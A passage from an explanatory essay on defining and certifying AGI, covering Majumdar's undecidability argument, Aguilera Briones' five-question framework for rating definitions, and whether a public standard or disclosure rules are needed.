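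One requirement is that access to tools must improve the agent's average performance. Oddly, this means an agent that already did every task perfectly without tools would not count as an AGI, because it could not improve.

As Majumdar points out, the verdict can change with the mix of tasks. Anyone can still write a standard, but it has to specify the mix, just as a driving test specifies the kinds of road. Some mixes are also more reasonable than others. If every task were a game of chess, Stockfish would easily meet the requirement for breadth, but nobody would accept that as a test of general intelligence.

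Majumdar's most striking theorem is that AGI is undecidable, meaning no computer program can always judge correctly from an agent's description whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, by which every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable. For any program P, one can build an agent that first runs P to the end and then behaves like a known AGI. If P never ends, the agent never does anything. A program that could always recognize an AGI could therefore be used to determine whether P ends, but Turing proved that no program can do this for every P.

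The time limit in Majumdar's own definition weakens the argument. If the agent has an hour for each task, the certifier can run it for an hour, and an agent still busy with P by then has failed. For tasks that a computer can simulate, the certifier could in principle run enough of them to estimate the agent's success rate as precisely as needed, leaving only agents exactly at the pass mark undecided.

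Even without a time limit, the theorem would rule out only a method that works for every possible agent, so testers could still reach a well-supported verdict on a particular one. Similarly, no method can decide for every program whether it will ever make an illegal chess move, but the coding agents that wrote chess engines could check their own engines very thoroughly by counting legal moves.

Majumdar also argues that no finite number of observations can settle the matter for every mix of tasks. His proof compares a mix in which the agent never fails with one in which it fails more often than the rules allow. But testers could easily tell these two cases apart. If the rules allow a failure rate of 5%, an agent that exceeds it has less than a 1 in 10^22 chance of completing 1,000 random tasks without failing.

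Systems near the pass mark are harder to judge. Suppose a standard requires success at 95% of tasks and testers try 1,000 at random. A system that succeeds at 970 has an estimated success rate of 97%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, so it very probably passes. One that succeeds at 955 has a margin of about 1.3 points, so its true rate could be above or below 95%. Testers could try more tasks or report that the result is uncertain. People find medical tests and opinion polls useful even though they have the same difficulty.

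### What a workable procedure would specify

Aguilera Briones' framework, published in June 2026, is a way to judge definitions of AGI rather than another definition. It assumes that the purpose is to reach a public verdict that independent evaluators could agree on. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five questions:

- Test: is there a test that a system could clearly pass or fail?
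- Breadth: does the definition fix a wide range of tasks in advance, or require success in unfamiliar conditions?
- Autonomy: does it state whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- Comparison: does it say exactly what person, group or other standard the system has to match?
- Stability: does the same rule give comparable results over time, with changes applying only to later tests?

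The ratings below measure how well one example of each type of definition would work as a public standard, not whether it describes intelligence correctly.

| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at many cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
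| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's definition, with the ARC-AGI tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

None of the five is rated high for stability. ARC Prize published each new version of its benchmark openly and explained the change, but scores on the first and second versions can't be compared directly. Huang's declaration would not appear in the table, because Aguilera Briones scores only definitions precise enough to show what they measure.

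A sixth part of the framework, which has no rating, records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones wants a company's interest in its own definition to be visible, without assuming that the interest makes the definition wrong. This matters because who decides can affect trust even when the definition stays the same, as it did when the OpenAI–Microsoft contract moved the decision from OpenAI to a panel.

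Who defines AGI matters most to those who have no say in the definition. Aguilera Briones notes that 19 Latin American countries receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, although they produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output. If such countries adopt definitions written by foreign companies, they may also adopt priorities that do not suit them. They don't need to write their own definitions, but they should be able to check a definition, dispute it and refuse later changes.

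A chess requirement, for example, would have to specify much more than "the system can learn chess." A more usable version might give the system the written rules and 100 hours of practice, then require it to finish at least 95 of 100 games without an illegal move. The system would play without a chess engine, and its results would be compared with those of a random sample of adults who had never played before and received the same rules and practice. An independent laboratory would run the test, publish the games and hear appeals. Any change to the pass mark would apply only to later systems.

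Even this version doesn't specify how to compare a person's 100 hours of practice with a machine's, and it covers only one task. A full standard would need similar decisions for every other task and a rule for combining the results.

### Whether anyone needs a standard

Aguilera Briones says a definition might serve three purposes besides public verdicts: helping people communicate, making forecasts and triggering precautions early. Each purpose needs a different kind of definition. For communication, a loose one like ISO's is often enough, since readers can tell from it that the subject is a broad system rather than a chess engine. Forecasters need a question with a definite answer, but they can write their own, as Metaculus did with its four requirements.

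The need for precautions is a poor reason to standardise the definition of AGI. If precautions applied only to systems declared to be AGI, they could miss a system that was excellent at cyberattacks and bad at most other things. It would be safer to base precautions on specific dangerous abilities and accept some false alarms. A public declaration of AGI should avoid false alarms, so a single threshold would not serve both purposes well.

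Contracts and bets about AGI need a verdict on whether it has arrived, but the parties can agree between themselves how to reach one. OpenAI and Microsoft did so, then removed most of the contract terms that depended on the verdict. A common standard would be more useful if many contracts or laws referred to AGI. A government that promised special taxes or protections "once AGI arrives", for example, would have to say who decides and how.

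Hanna and Bender would probably consider even this a mistake. They see AGI as a vague idea that helps executives attract money and avoid accountability, and they recommend asking what social or political problems people who invoke it want to cover up. An official certificate could make claims of AGI more persuasive without making them more informative, which is a serious risk if the certificate gives only a yes or no.

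A disclosure standard would avoid much of this risk. It would let people use any definition of AGI if they stated the tasks, the comparator, the tools allowed, the pass mark, who ran the tests and any financial interest in the result. Brockman and Huang could still have made their claims in September 2026, but they would have had to say what Astra had done to justify them, and Marcus would have had to support his denial in the same way.
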